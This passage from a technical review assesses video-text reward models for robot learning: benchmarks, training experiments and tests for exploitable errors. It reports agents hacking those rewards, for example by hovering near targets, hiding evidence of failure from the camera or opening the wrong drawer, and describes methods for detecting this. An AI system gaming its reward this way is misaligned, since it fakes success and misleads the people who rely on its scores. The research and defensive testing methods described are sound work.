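One way to create examples of partial success or failure is to keep the video and change the instruction. A vision-language model describes what the robot did, and a language model proposes a different instruction that the video would satisfy only partly or not at all. A final check rejects examples with the wrong grade. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, the new instruction might be to put the pepper on a shelf, which earns partial credit, or to clean the pot, which earns none. Lee and colleagues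 call these instructions counterfactual. The other way is to keep the original instruction and end the video before the robot finishes the task.

Lee and colleagues added RoboArena, a set of real-world attempts by robot policies that people had scored from 0 to 100, and converted the scores to the five grades. A grade of 2 means a small but insufficient change, and a 3 means good progress that misses major requirements. They chose grades because, in simulation, agents learned faster from a model that predicted progress than from one that predicted only success or failure.

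No task description appears in both RoboReward's 45,072 training examples and its 2,831 test examples. This removes exact repeats, but two phrasings of the same task can still be split between training and test. *Robometer* criticizes earlier evaluations of reward models for testing on the same source datasets used in training. That applies here too, since the arms, cameras and rooms in both sets come from the same sources, so the benchmark mostly tests RoboReward on new instructions in familiar settings.

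The main measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's grade $\hat r_i$ and the correct grade $r_i$:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_i - r_i| .$$

| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
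| Qwen3-VL-8B (RoboReward-8B before fine-tuning) | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (RoboReward-4B before fine-tuning) | 1.032 | 0.929 |

The overall error is an average over source datasets, not episodes. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 test episodes, but the published figures imply that it gets only about a twentieth of the weight. Nearly all the remaining weight goes to demonstrations that succeeded at their original task but were given a different instruction or had their ending cut.

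One of the paper's main conclusions is that artificial failures are necessary for training a general reward model. When Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model without them, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. On RoboArena, however, the error was 0.797 without them and 0.806 with them. Training on artificial failures taught the model to recognise those that the same procedure had put into the test set, but it made little difference to the model's grades for robots that had actually failed.

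The averages also hide large differences between datasets. RoboReward-8B had the lowest overall error of the 22 models but was off by 1.394 grades on one dataset of a two-armed robot.

### What an error of 0.67 points means for training

If the five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2. RoboReward-8B's error of 0.665 is a little over half of that, so its grades are useful but far from precise.

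The same average error can come from different mistakes. Two thirds of the grades could be wrong by one point, or one in six could be wrong by four. If the model grades nearly everything a point too low, better attempts still tend to earn more, and an agent can learn from the grades. Giving a 5 to one in six complete failures is more dangerous, especially if the agent can earn it each time by repeating the same movement. Even a one-point error can be serious, because an agent that gets a 5 for an attempt that deserves a 4 earns nothing more by finishing the task.

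On three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of agents trained on it. But they compared an untrained model with versions of it at different stages of fine-tuning, and measured accuracy on new episodes of the same tasks. Their result is therefore better evidence for training a given reward model longer than for choosing between two unrelated models by their error on a broad benchmark.

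They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks in settings that RoboReward had never seen. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human verdicts | 75% | 90% |

An error of 0.665 was therefore compatible with substantial learning on both tasks. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's error was only a quarter of a point higher, but its agent barely improved at moving the monkey. Two tasks can't establish an error threshold, but they show that a small difference in average error can accompany a large difference in results.

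### New labs for Robometer

*Robometer* trains its reward model on about a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. The model learns both to predict progress and to identify which of two videos shows the better attempt. These comparisons let it learn from failed attempts that have no progress labels, because a failed attempt only has to rank below a successful one.

Researchers at three universities recorded new videos for the evaluation, so none of the fine-tuned reward models compared could have trained on them. The test set has 976 trajectories according to the paper's text, but 571 according to its table. Kendall's tau measures how closely a model's final scores match the correct order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Robometer scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward-4B and 0.47 for RoboReward-8B. Without ties, 0.64 means that the model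 ordered 82% of pairs correctly. Robometer still scored 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so its larger dataset explains only part of its lead.

VOC was much less informative on the same videos. A version of Robometer trained only to predict progress had a VOC of 0.93 and a tau of 0.31. Adding comparisons and real failures doubled the tau to 0.64, but VOC rose only to 0.94.

The model was also much better at telling tasks apart than at judging quality. It picked the video that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time when the two videos showed different tasks, and the better of two attempts of different quality 82.5% of the time. Judging quality matters more for training, where an agent has to choose between better and worse attempts at one task.

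### Describing first, judging afterwards

In November 2026, Memmel, Yin and colleagues proposed a reward that needs no robot training data, in *D&A*. Their starting point was that a model given the instruction tends to treat the robot as following it. They asked GPT-5.3 to reward a robot for "unfolding the shirt", using a video of the robot folding one. The model wrote a program that rewarded any change in the picture.

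D&A (short for Describe & Assess) therefore divides the work into three model calls. The first lists the objects in the scene, both relevant and irrelevant, using the instruction to choose how to name them. The second describes what happens in the video without access to the instruction. The third receives the instruction and the description but not the video. It writes down what success would look like, then scores each moment from 0 to 1.

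Hiding the instruction isn't enough by itself. On *Robometer*'s test set, a single prompt to Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a tau of 0.486. Separating description from assessment lowered it to 0.343, because the description left out relevant objects. Adding the list of objects raised it to 0.546, and adding the written success criterion raised it to 0.626.

Memmel and colleagues also recorded a new benchmark of 14 tasks, with 27 successes and 27 failures. Each video has ten paraphrased instructions, which test the effect of wording but don't add independent videos. With Gemini 3 Flash, D&A had a tau of 0.67, compared with 0.56 for Robometer, 0.43 for RoboReward and about 0.44 for the same model with a single prompt. With GPT-6 Astra, D&A had the best results on this benchmark, on *Robometer*'s test set and on RoboRewardBench, though Gemini 4 Argon did slightly better on *Robometer*'s set (0.734 against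 0.714). The specially trained Robometer model had 0.64 on that set. For ranking attempts in new places, a strong general model with a good procedure now does better than a smaller model trained on a million robot trajectories.

D&A also worked as a training reward on a task where the robot had to put a banana in a bowl but kept picking up an ice cream cone. Success rose from 10% to 100% in about 90 minutes, while an agent trained on TOPReward reached only 5%. One weakness is that the model that assigns the score receives only the description, and Memmel and colleagues note that exact distances and positions are hard to put into words. If an arm hides the gap in a drawer and the drawer is described as shut, the written criterion can't correct the error.

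### Why more tasks don't reveal the worst error

Held-out tasks are a sample of what benchmark designers thought of. An optimiser stays inside one task and looks for the behaviour that the reward overrates most. If $e_k(b)$ is how far the reward overrates behaviour $b$ on task $k$, a benchmark estimates the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{b \sim \mathcal D_k}\big[\,|e_k(b)|\,\big],$$

where $\mathcal D_k$ is the mix of recorded attempts at task $k$. The danger in training depends more on $\max_{b \in \mathcal B_k} e_k(b)$, where $\mathcal B_k$ is everything the agent could learn to do on that task.

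Suppose a benchmark has 100 new tasks with 20 recorded failures each, and on every task the robot can earn full reward by parking its arm in front of the camera. If one failure in 1,000 shows this pose, the benchmark contains about two examples. If the reward model scores both as successes, its accuracy on failures falls by only 0.1 percentage points, yet an agent could exploit the reward on all 100 tasks. With 1,000 tasks, there would be about 20 examples among 20,000 failures, and accuracy would still fall by 0.1 points. Adding tasks makes the average more precise but doesn't increase the pose's effect on it.

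A model that generalises well can also generalise its errors. If it misses a hidden gap when judging drawers, it may make the same mistake with doors and cupboards. As Wang and colleagues argue, covering many tasks doesn't establish that a model tracks any one of them accurately.

RoboReward was vulnerable in this way. *Robometer* describes an experiment in which a robot was trained to take a bowl from a cluttered dish rack, using RoboReward-4B to detect success. RoboReward-4B labelled 51 training attempts as successes, but 45 of them were failures, often because the robot had picked up something else. It made these errors even though Lee and colleagues had used counterfactual instructions to make RoboReward's judgments depend on the instruction. The Robometer model labelled 18 attempts as successes, all correctly, although it judged a different agent's attempts. The agent trained with RoboReward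 still improved from 20% to 55% success, while the one trained with Robometer reached 85%.

In a second task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The starting policy tended to drop the corn beside the pot, and RoboReward often gave this a 5, only a point or two above the 3 or 4 it might deserve under RoboReward's own rubric. After training, the success rate was still 20%, and the robot dropped corn into various parts of the dish rack.

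## Training an agent on the reward and checking true success

The most direct way to test a video-text reward is to train an agent on it and see whether the agent learns the task. This test includes the agent's search for high scores, which a comparison on recorded episodes leaves out. But the outcome also depends on the algorithm, the starting policy and the length of training, so an agent can fail with a good reward or succeed with a bad one.

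### Two curves

During training, the agent receives only the video-text reward. At regular intervals the researcher runs the current policy for $n$ episodes and records two averages,

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat g_i, \qquad J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i ,$$

where $\hat g_i$ is the return of episode $i$ under the video-text reward, and $y_i$ is 1 if a success detector or a person judges that the episode succeeded and 0 otherwise. The researcher then plots both against the number of training steps.

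If $\hat J$ rises while $J$ stays near zero, the agent is hacking the reward. If neither rises, the agent has found no behavior that earns a higher reward. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) calls failures without rising reward "signal-limited".

Keeping the true outcome from the agent takes some care. Many simulators end an episode as soon as the task succeeds, and an agent can learn from the early ending, so Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) switched this off in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. Researchers can also leak the true outcome by using $J$ to choose settings. For example, Baumli and colleagues trained agents to open phone apps and found that describing the finished screen ("Screenshot of [app] on Android") worked better as a task sentence than naming the action ("Open [app]"). They learned this by comparing true returns, which requires a success detector.

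### A good reward that fails and a bad one that passes

Gleave and colleagues call this test the rollout method. It gives a false negative when a faithful reward fails the test because the learning algorithm failed. It gives a false positive when a reward passes despite being wrong about situations the trained agent never enters.

The earlier example of the drawer torn off its rails is a false positive. Gleave and colleagues give a general version in which the user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. If the true values of A, B and C are, say, 1, 0.5 and 0, an agent that can no longer reach A goes to C and earns 0, although it could have earned 0.5 by going to B.

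A partial remedy is to train again in a changed environment. Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in the maze where they had tested Mirage, so that a policy from the first maze would run straight into it, and then trained new policies on the same rewards. The reward learned by regression again did well (a true return of −6.30), and so did the one learned from comparisons (−5.04). The two AIRL rewards and Mirage failed again.

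Policies trained on the true reward scored −6.59 in the second maze, lower than those trained on the comparison reward. No reward can be more faithful than the true one, so the gap must come from chance or from how easily the algorithm learned from each reward.

To detect a false negative, the researcher needs a control run, in which the same algorithm trains on the true reward from the same starting policy for the same number of steps. If the control also fails, the researcher learns nothing about the video-text reward from the test. On the four Meta-World tasks that Gumbsch and colleagues used, agents trained on true success peaked at around 60% to 80%. If an agent trained on a video-text reward reached 60% there, it would be close to the best the set-up allowed, though 60% looks mediocre on its own.

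### CLIP rewards in a virtual house and on a phone

Baumli and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an early and fairly clean use of the procedure in 2023, training agents in two settings. In Playhouse, a simulated home seen through the agent's eyes, the agent had to find an object, lift it, or put it near another object. In AndroidEnv, an emulated phone, it had to open one of ten common apps, or one of a larger set that added fifty less familiar apps.

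The agents started from random behaviour and trained only on the yes-or-no CLIP reward described earlier, while the simulator logged the true reward. Both rewards rose in every group of tasks. The true reward stayed below the CLIP reward throughout, which Baumli and colleagues attribute to errors in the CLIP reward.

Those errors may not account for the whole gap. The published plots compare the CLIP return during training with the true return on held-out goals. An agent usually does somewhat worse on goals it wasn't trained on, so the true curve could be lower even if CLIP scored every episode correctly. Isolating the reward's errors requires measuring both returns on the same episodes.

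Baumli and colleagues also tested whether offline accuracy predicts the result of training. They compared CLIP models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a fixed set of Playhouse trajectories, and larger models had better precision-recall curves. Agents trained on the larger models' rewards also earned higher true returns, so the offline test ranked these related models in order of their usefulness for training. The relation is not always this smooth, since success jumped suddenly in the kneeling experiment.

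### "Within the training budget"

Baumli and colleagues report that they saw no reward hacking within the training budget. They define reward hacking as the true reward dropping off while the CLIP reward continues to increase.

The definition, like the one in *Correlated Proxies*, requires true success to fall. An agent whose true success stopped rising at 30% while its CLIP reward kept climbing would not meet either definition.

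The qualifier matters because an agent needs time to find an error. Suppose that in each episode it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stumbling on a view that fools the model. The chance that it has never done so is

$$\left(1 - 10^{-5}\right)^{N}$$

after $N$ episodes, which is 61% after 50,000 episodes and 5% after 300,000. Real exploration isn't this regular, since the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, and it may have to meet the view several times before it learns to repeat it. Still, a run that ends without hacking mainly rules out errors that were easy to find in that time.

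The form of the reward probably helped as well. The reward was at most 1, and the episode ended as soon as the agent received it. A false success could never earn more than a real one, and the agent could not collect the same false reward twice in an episode. An agent that has already learned to lift the cup has little reason to switch to a trick, unless the trick is quicker or more reliable. When the reward is the raw CLIP similarity at every step, the total has no such limit, and an agent can keep collecting reward by holding a misleading pose for the rest of the episode.

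### Rising reward, no success

Gumbsch and colleagues report a reward that fails this test. They used Assemble-Nut, a Meta-World task in which a robot arm has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The reward came from Qwen3-VL-8B, a generative model that answered 1 or 0 when asked whether the robot had completed the task. The average predicted reward over five training runs rose during training, but the agent never completed the task, even though the learning algorithm could also draw on a policy that imitated successful demonstrations.

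In this run, they queried the model at every time step to show the effect clearly. In their other experiments, they queried it only once, at the end of each episode. Frequent queries give an agent many more chances to collect a false positive. The model also tended to give false positives while the robot was still picking up the nut, a state the robot could reach quickly and then hold.

Before training, Gumbsch and colleagues had tested the model on clips cut from three demonstrations. It accepted 5.3% of the clips in which the task was unfinished, a false positive rate that would produce about five false rewards over a 100-step episode. It accepted even fewer of the clips in which the nut was on the peg, only 0.6%. Its balanced accuracy was under 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from chance.

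Demo2Reward leaves the model unchanged and searches for better wording of the task. A second model proposes new instructions, and the search keeps those that do best on the demonstration clips, penalizing false positives far more than missed successes. The table shows the results for four tasks.

| Task | False positive rate, before | Recall, before | False positive rate, after | Recall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
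| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% | 0.6% | 0% | 14.9% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| PickPlace-Can | 26.1% | 100% | 0% | 68.8% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 1.4% | 33.3% | 0% | 6.7% |

The zeros in the fourth column are optimistic, since the search chose each instruction for its score on these same clips. Training was a better test, and agents learned better with the new instructions. On NutAssembly-Square they did so even though recall had dropped from a third to a fifteenth, which is good evidence that false positives did more harm there than missed successes. On Stick-Pull, the original wording led the model to reject every clip, whether or not the task was finished, so an agent could neither exploit the reward nor learn from it.

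Schroeder and colleagues looked for both kinds of failure on a larger scale. They trained agents, starting from random behaviour, on 40 robot tasks with no reward except a model's estimate of progress. For each task they plotted perceived success (the model's highest progress estimate in each episode, averaged over episodes) against true success. With GPT-5 as the reward model, agents reached 50% success on 7 tasks, and with Gemini on 5. Most of the remaining tasks had high perceived success and almost no true success. With SOLE-R1, a model the researchers trained for this purpose, agents reached 50% on 24 tasks, and the failures mostly scored low on both measures.

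Perceived success uses the highest value in an episode, so one misjudged frame can raise it, and the measure may exaggerate how thoroughly an agent fooled the model. But other evidence also suggests that agents fool reward models. Schroeder and colleagues read 100 rollouts and found that in 42% of GPT-5's cases and 9% of SOLE-R1's, the main error was reporting a success that had not happened. When they trained a version of SOLE-R1 without real failed attempts, agents hacked it more often, learning to hover near the target or hide the evidence of failure from the camera.

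### Four rewards, one trained policy each

*SOLE-R1* and *From Demonstrations to Rewards* started from weak or random policies. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) instead started from a policy that already solved simulated tasks from the ManiSkill3 benchmark more than half the time. They refined it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, for 30 rounds, or about 768,000 time steps. For each of the four video-text rewards in the table, a generative model scored every tenth step.

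| Training reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% ± 3.3 |
| TOPReward | 51.1% ± 1.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | 53.4% ± 1.9 |
| Robometer-4B | 57.4% ± 1.2 |
| Large Reward Models, progress version | 58.9% ± 2.2 |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% ± 1.9 |

The design is fair because it uses the same algorithm, starting policy and budget for every reward. It also includes a control trained on the simulator's own true reward. That control gained only 5 points, which left too little room to separate a very good video-text reward from a fairly good one.

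The ± figures are standard deviations over five evaluations of a single trained policy. They measure variation from new starting positions but not from retraining the policy, which is usually the larger source in reinforcement learning. Even ignoring the variation from retraining, the progress model's lead over Robometer is only about 1.4 standard errors. Wu and colleagues also tried their progress model at two other query intervals and got 57.8% and 56.8%, so the table shows the best of three results for their model and one result for each of the others.

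The policy performed worse after training with TOPReward or RoboReward than before. The rewards may have misled the agent, but a single unlucky training run could also explain the drop, particularly for RoboReward, where the policy ended only about 2 points below its starting score.

Wu and colleagues then measured the reward's agreement with the simulator again, on rollouts from the trained policy, which few other studies do. This is a good way to look for hacking, because if the agent had learned to exploit the reward, the reward would score many of its episodes wrongly and agreement would fall. Instead, the progress model's AUROC rose from 0.874 on the starting policy's rollouts to 0.950 on the trained policy's, and its pairwise accuracy rose from 80.1% to 93.4%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the trained policy visiting successful states more often, which presumably makes the episodes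 easier to judge. The result is reassuring about this run, but training had changed the success rate by only about 3 points, so it put little optimization pressure on the reward.

A separate experiment on real robots shows why results should be reported for each task. Wu and colleagues collected 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored them, and trained the policy to imitate the highest-scoring attempts. With scores from an untuned Qwen3-VL model, success at pulling a tissue from its box rose from 8% to 95%, while success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%. Average success over the four tasks rose by 13 percentage points, so reporting only the average would have hidden the decline in drawer opening.

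### When success and the wrong behaviour rise together

An agent whose true success rate rises may also have learned behavior its owner didn't want. In *CriticHack* (October 2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted an episode as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer at least 20 mm further and did not complete the task. Before training, 17.2% of episodes succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-drawer failures. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

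| Training reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's success signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both $\hat J$ and $J$ rise in the Robometer runs, so the reward would pass a check that only compared those two curves. Only the count of wrong-drawer failures, together with the control runs, shows that training on the reward increased these failures as well as true successes. Wrong-drawer failures also increased on a physical arm, from 8.3% of trials with the starting policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on true success.

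The explanation is simple. Most failures at the start were clumsy attempts that moved nothing much, and Robometer scored them low. Its average score was 0.32 over all episodes, 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting policy. When the penalty is strong, the share $p(c)$ of episodes with outcome $c$ changes to roughly

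$$p(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right],$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the average reward for that outcome and $\bar r$ the average over all episodes. Any outcome that scores above the average becomes more common. Opening the wrong drawer didn't have to score higher than success, only higher than flailing.

Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 for separating successes from all failures, but 0.539, barely better than chance, for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures alone. The overall figure hid this weakness because most failures were the clumsy ones.

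The formula also suggests a check before training. The researcher runs the starting policy once, labels the outcomes and sees whether any unwanted outcome scores above the episodes it would replace. Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 episodes for this, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, but it only covers outcomes that the starting policy already produces and that someone thought to label.

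The choice of algorithm also affected whether true success improved. It rose in the main experiment, which used PPO. Luo and colleagues also tested GRPO in a restricted version of the drawer task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to an otherwise frozen policy. GRPO concentrated on the inputs with the highest Robometer scores, wrong-drawer failures became dominant, and true success fell in both runs.

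### Adding true success to the reward

Some well-known results come from agents trained on more than the video-text reward. *MineDojo* trained agents on eight Minecraft tasks that have a success detector, and added the detector's output to MineCLIP's score. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs with the attention version of MineCLIP.

| Task | MineCLIP plus true success | Hand-written dense reward | True success only |
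|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0.3 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 47.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 8.8 |
| Fight a pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 |
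| Average | 37.2 | 44.6 | 7.2 |

Agents rewarded only for true success rarely achieved it by chance, and adding MineCLIP's score raised their average success rate from 7% to 37%. With the original CLIP, which was not trained on Minecraft, agents scored 0% on all eight tasks, even fighting spiders, where rewarding true success alone had produced a 48% success rate.

These runs cannot show whether MineCLIP is safe to optimise alone, because in any mixed reward the added term can hide errors in the other. In the earlier example, the humanoid received a higher video-text reward for a misleading crouch (0.45 per step) than for kneeling (0.30). If the designer adds 1 for each step of true kneeling, the total is 1.30 for kneeling and still 0.45 for crouching, so the agent kneels even though the video-text reward still favours the crouch.

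*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) combines the true reward with MineCLIP's in a similar way. It gives the agent a reward of 1 for obtaining the target item, and a small bonus whenever MineCLIP's score, averaged over recent steps, reaches a new high for the episode. The bonus is 0.005 times the amount by which the score exceeds a baseline, so a score 4 points above the baseline adds only 0.02. With weights like these, the true reward determines most of what the agent finally learns, and MineCLIP mainly helps the agent learn it.

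### Why a p-value of 0.40 does not show equality

*MineDojo* compares the first two columns of the table with a paired t-test, gets a p-value of 0.3991, and concludes that MineCLIP and the hand-written rewards are comparable. The p-value measures how surprising the observed difference would be if there were no true difference. A large p-value means that the data do not rule out equality, but they may not rule out a big difference either.

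The table contains enough information to check. The hand-written reward led by 7.4 points on average, and the differences between tasks had a standard deviation of 23.2 points. With eight tasks, the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{23.2}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 8.2 ,$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs from −12 to +27 points. So the results fit a MineCLIP reward that is 12 points better than the hand-written one, and equally a reward that is 27 points worse. With this much variation, eight tasks would reveal a true gap of 10 points only about one time in five. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 45 tasks.

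The average also hides large differences between tasks. MineCLIP was 35 points ahead on hunting cows but 40 and 34 points behind on the two sheep tasks, so the average is weak grounds for calling the rewards comparable.

Even the interval of −12 to +27 is probably too narrow. It treats the eight tasks as independent, but one agent learned all four animal tasks and another learned all four fighting tasks, so a bad training run would affect several results at once. Results also varied widely between training runs. For example, the result of 64.5 ± 37.1 for milking a cow could come from two runs near 90% and one near 12%.

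To support a claim of equality, the researcher should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say 5 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

### Which checkpoint, and how many runs

Training produces a series of checkpoints, and researchers often report only one. In a hypothetical run, true success climbs to 70% after 400,000 steps and then falls to 20% by the millionth, while the video-text reward keeps rising. Reporting the checkpoint with the best true success gives 70% and hides the reward hacking. Somebody who uses the reward because no success detector exists would have to choose the checkpoint with the highest reward, and would end up with the agent that succeeds 20% of the time.

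Choosing the best of several training runs by video-text reward also favours runs whose reward is too high by chance. Suppose each run's average reward equals its true return plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, half of the chosen run's lead over the average run is error. The chosen run's true success is still worth reporting, as Rocamonde and colleagues did for their humanoid, but its video-text reward will overstate its performance.

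With few training runs, a researcher may miss reward hacking. If an agent finds the exploit in one run out of five, there is a 51% chance that it won't appear in any of three runs, and an 11% chance that it won't appear in any of ten. Averaging over runs can also hide it, since four runs with 90% true success and one with 0% average 72%, which looks like moderate success.

### What a sound report contains

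At minimum, the report should plot the video-text reward and true success for each training run, measured on the same episodes. The video-text reward should be the agent's only reward. If a task is too hard to learn that way, a run that adds true success to the reward is still useful, provided the report labels it as a test of whether the video-text reward helps and includes a run on true success alone for comparison. A control run trained on the true reward shows how much the algorithm could have achieved.

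Training should continue well past the point where true success levels off, because that is when the agent is most likely to start raising its reward by exploiting flaws in it. The report should state the number of training steps, so that readers know how much training a finding of "no hacking observed" covers. Repeating the test with a second algorithm takes more compute but is worth it. Gumbsch and colleagues used two algorithms, and the experiments by Luo and colleagues show how much the choice can matter.

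Someone should also watch or classify the failures after training and compare them with those from before, since a success rate doesn't show what happens in failed episodes. The report should also give true success at the checkpoint with the highest video-text reward, next to the highest true success at any checkpoint. If the first figure is much lower, the reward kept rising after it had stopped guiding the agent towards the task.

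## Tests that look for exploitable errors directly

Training runs are expensive, and each reveals an exploit only if the agent happens to find it. Researchers can also search for false positives directly by constructing video-text pairs that should score low, labeling the highest-scoring clips, or using a trained agent's failures in the next round of testing.

### Altering the video or the instruction

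An altered-pair test takes a video and an instruction that match, and changes one of them so that they no longer do. A video of a robot closing a drawer, played backwards, shows a drawer opening. For a task with two steps, the researcher can swap the steps in the video or cut the second one. The score should then fall. Nobody has to label the new pair, because the alteration itself creates the mismatch, provided it really changes the outcome. (A reversed video of a robot wiping a table still shows a robot wiping a table.)

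A small fall isn't enough. Suppose matching pairs score 0.30 on average, videos with unrelated instructions 0.20 and altered pairs 0.28. The share of the reward that survives the alteration is

$$\frac{\bar s_{\text{altered}} - \bar s_{\text{unrelated}}}{\bar s_{\text{matching}} - \bar s_{\text{unrelated}}} = \frac{0.28-0.20}{0.30-0.20} = 80\%.$$

An agent that left out the second step would lose only a fifth of what it could gain by doing the whole task.

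In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive models for exploitable errors in three games. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure from a series of rooms. In the Minigrid task, the agent must touch several objects in a given order. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP and X-CLIP, a related model trained on videos and text, on expert play from each game. They then reversed videos, negated instructions ("do not" do the task), swapped the order of steps and removed steps. The models still gave the altered video-text pairs high scores in all three games, even though the fine-tuning data had included similar pairs as wrong answers.

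Of these failures, a score that stays high when a step is missing is more dangerous than one that mishandles "not", because an agent can easily do the first step and stop. Language models often handle "not" badly, but hardly anyone would train an agent on an instruction to avoid something.

The result also depends on how close the altered instruction is to the original. Luo and colleagues used Robometer to rescore 3,584 recorded episodes of their drawer task, changing only the instruction.

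| Instruction | Average score, middle drawer opened | Average score, wrong-drawer failures (upper drawer pulled) |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

When the instruction named the top drawer, Robometer scored episodes in which the robot had opened the middle drawer higher than before. It would have received a perfect score on a test that used only the cup instruction. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. When the instruction asked for the top drawer, it gave an average grade of 4.91 to episodes with the middle drawer open and 4.83 to those with the top drawer open.

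Both models were trained on mismatched instructions, and *Robometer* was also trained on videos with a segment played in reverse. A model can therefore pass tests that use the easier alterations because it was trained on them. Liang and colleagues avoid artificial footage by pairing real robot episodes that differ in one respect, such as whether the object ended up in the right place. They point out that ordinary test sets contain few such cases.

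The reverse test is to reword an instruction without changing its meaning and check that the score stays the same. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 21,673 paraphrases for 2,390 real-robot videos. They counted how often a video received a failing grade (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing grade (4 or 5) under another. When the paraphrases described the goal instead of the action, or vice versa, this happened for 61% of videos with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% with GPT-5.1 and 11% with RoboReward-8B. The benchmark draws on RoboReward's test data, which probably helped RoboReward.

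Each contradiction proves that at least one of the grades is wrong, even if no one knows the correct grade. An agent can't directly exploit the contradiction, since training normally uses a single wording. But it means that whether a particular failure earns a high reward can depend on how someone phrased the task.

### Rewards for falling off a cliff

Huang and colleagues then trained agents, using only CLIP because X-CLIP had done no better after fine-tuning. Of the two reward designs they tried, Pixl2R scores the latest frame and ELLM- scores a stretch of recent frames. The agent followed a list of instructions from an expert's walkthrough and received the similarity score for the current instruction on top of the game's own sparse reward. Once it had collected a total of 2.0 for an instruction, it was given the next one, whether or not it had completed the first.

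The main comparison was with DEIR, which ignores the instructions and rewards the agent for seeing new things. The scores below combine the success rates on each game's subtasks using a form of geometric mean.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter | Average difference from DEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEIR (novelty) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | |
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
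| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |

Agents with a video-text reward scored below the novelty-seeking agents in every game, and also below agents with no added reward, although the differences were small in Montezuma's Revenge.

To see what had gone wrong, Huang and colleagues mapped where agents received reward. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where the goal is to take a key and leave, agents earned reward across large parts of the room, and even for falling off cliffs. The other two games have no fixed camera view, so the researchers measured how many steps before or after the real goal each reward arrived. Many rewards were false positives that came too early. In Minigrid, the model also missed many real successes, probably because the game's abstract shapes look nothing like the photographs CLIP was trained on.

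Accuracy on recorded clips had given little indication of these errors. For Crafter, Huang and colleagues report a precision of 0.98 on test data, and conclude that false positives appear when agents behave differently from the examples in that data. But the published figures are inconsistent. For ELLM-, a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97 would give an F1 of 0.98, but the table lists 0.85, which would imply a precision of about 0.76 at that recall. The gap in precision between the recorded test and training may therefore be smaller than reported.

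The Crafter results are also the weakest evidence against the reward itself. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed list of instructions hindered the agents because it did not cover events such as a zombie attack, so even a reward that perfectly measured whether agents followed the list might have produced a poor player.

### False positives against missed successes

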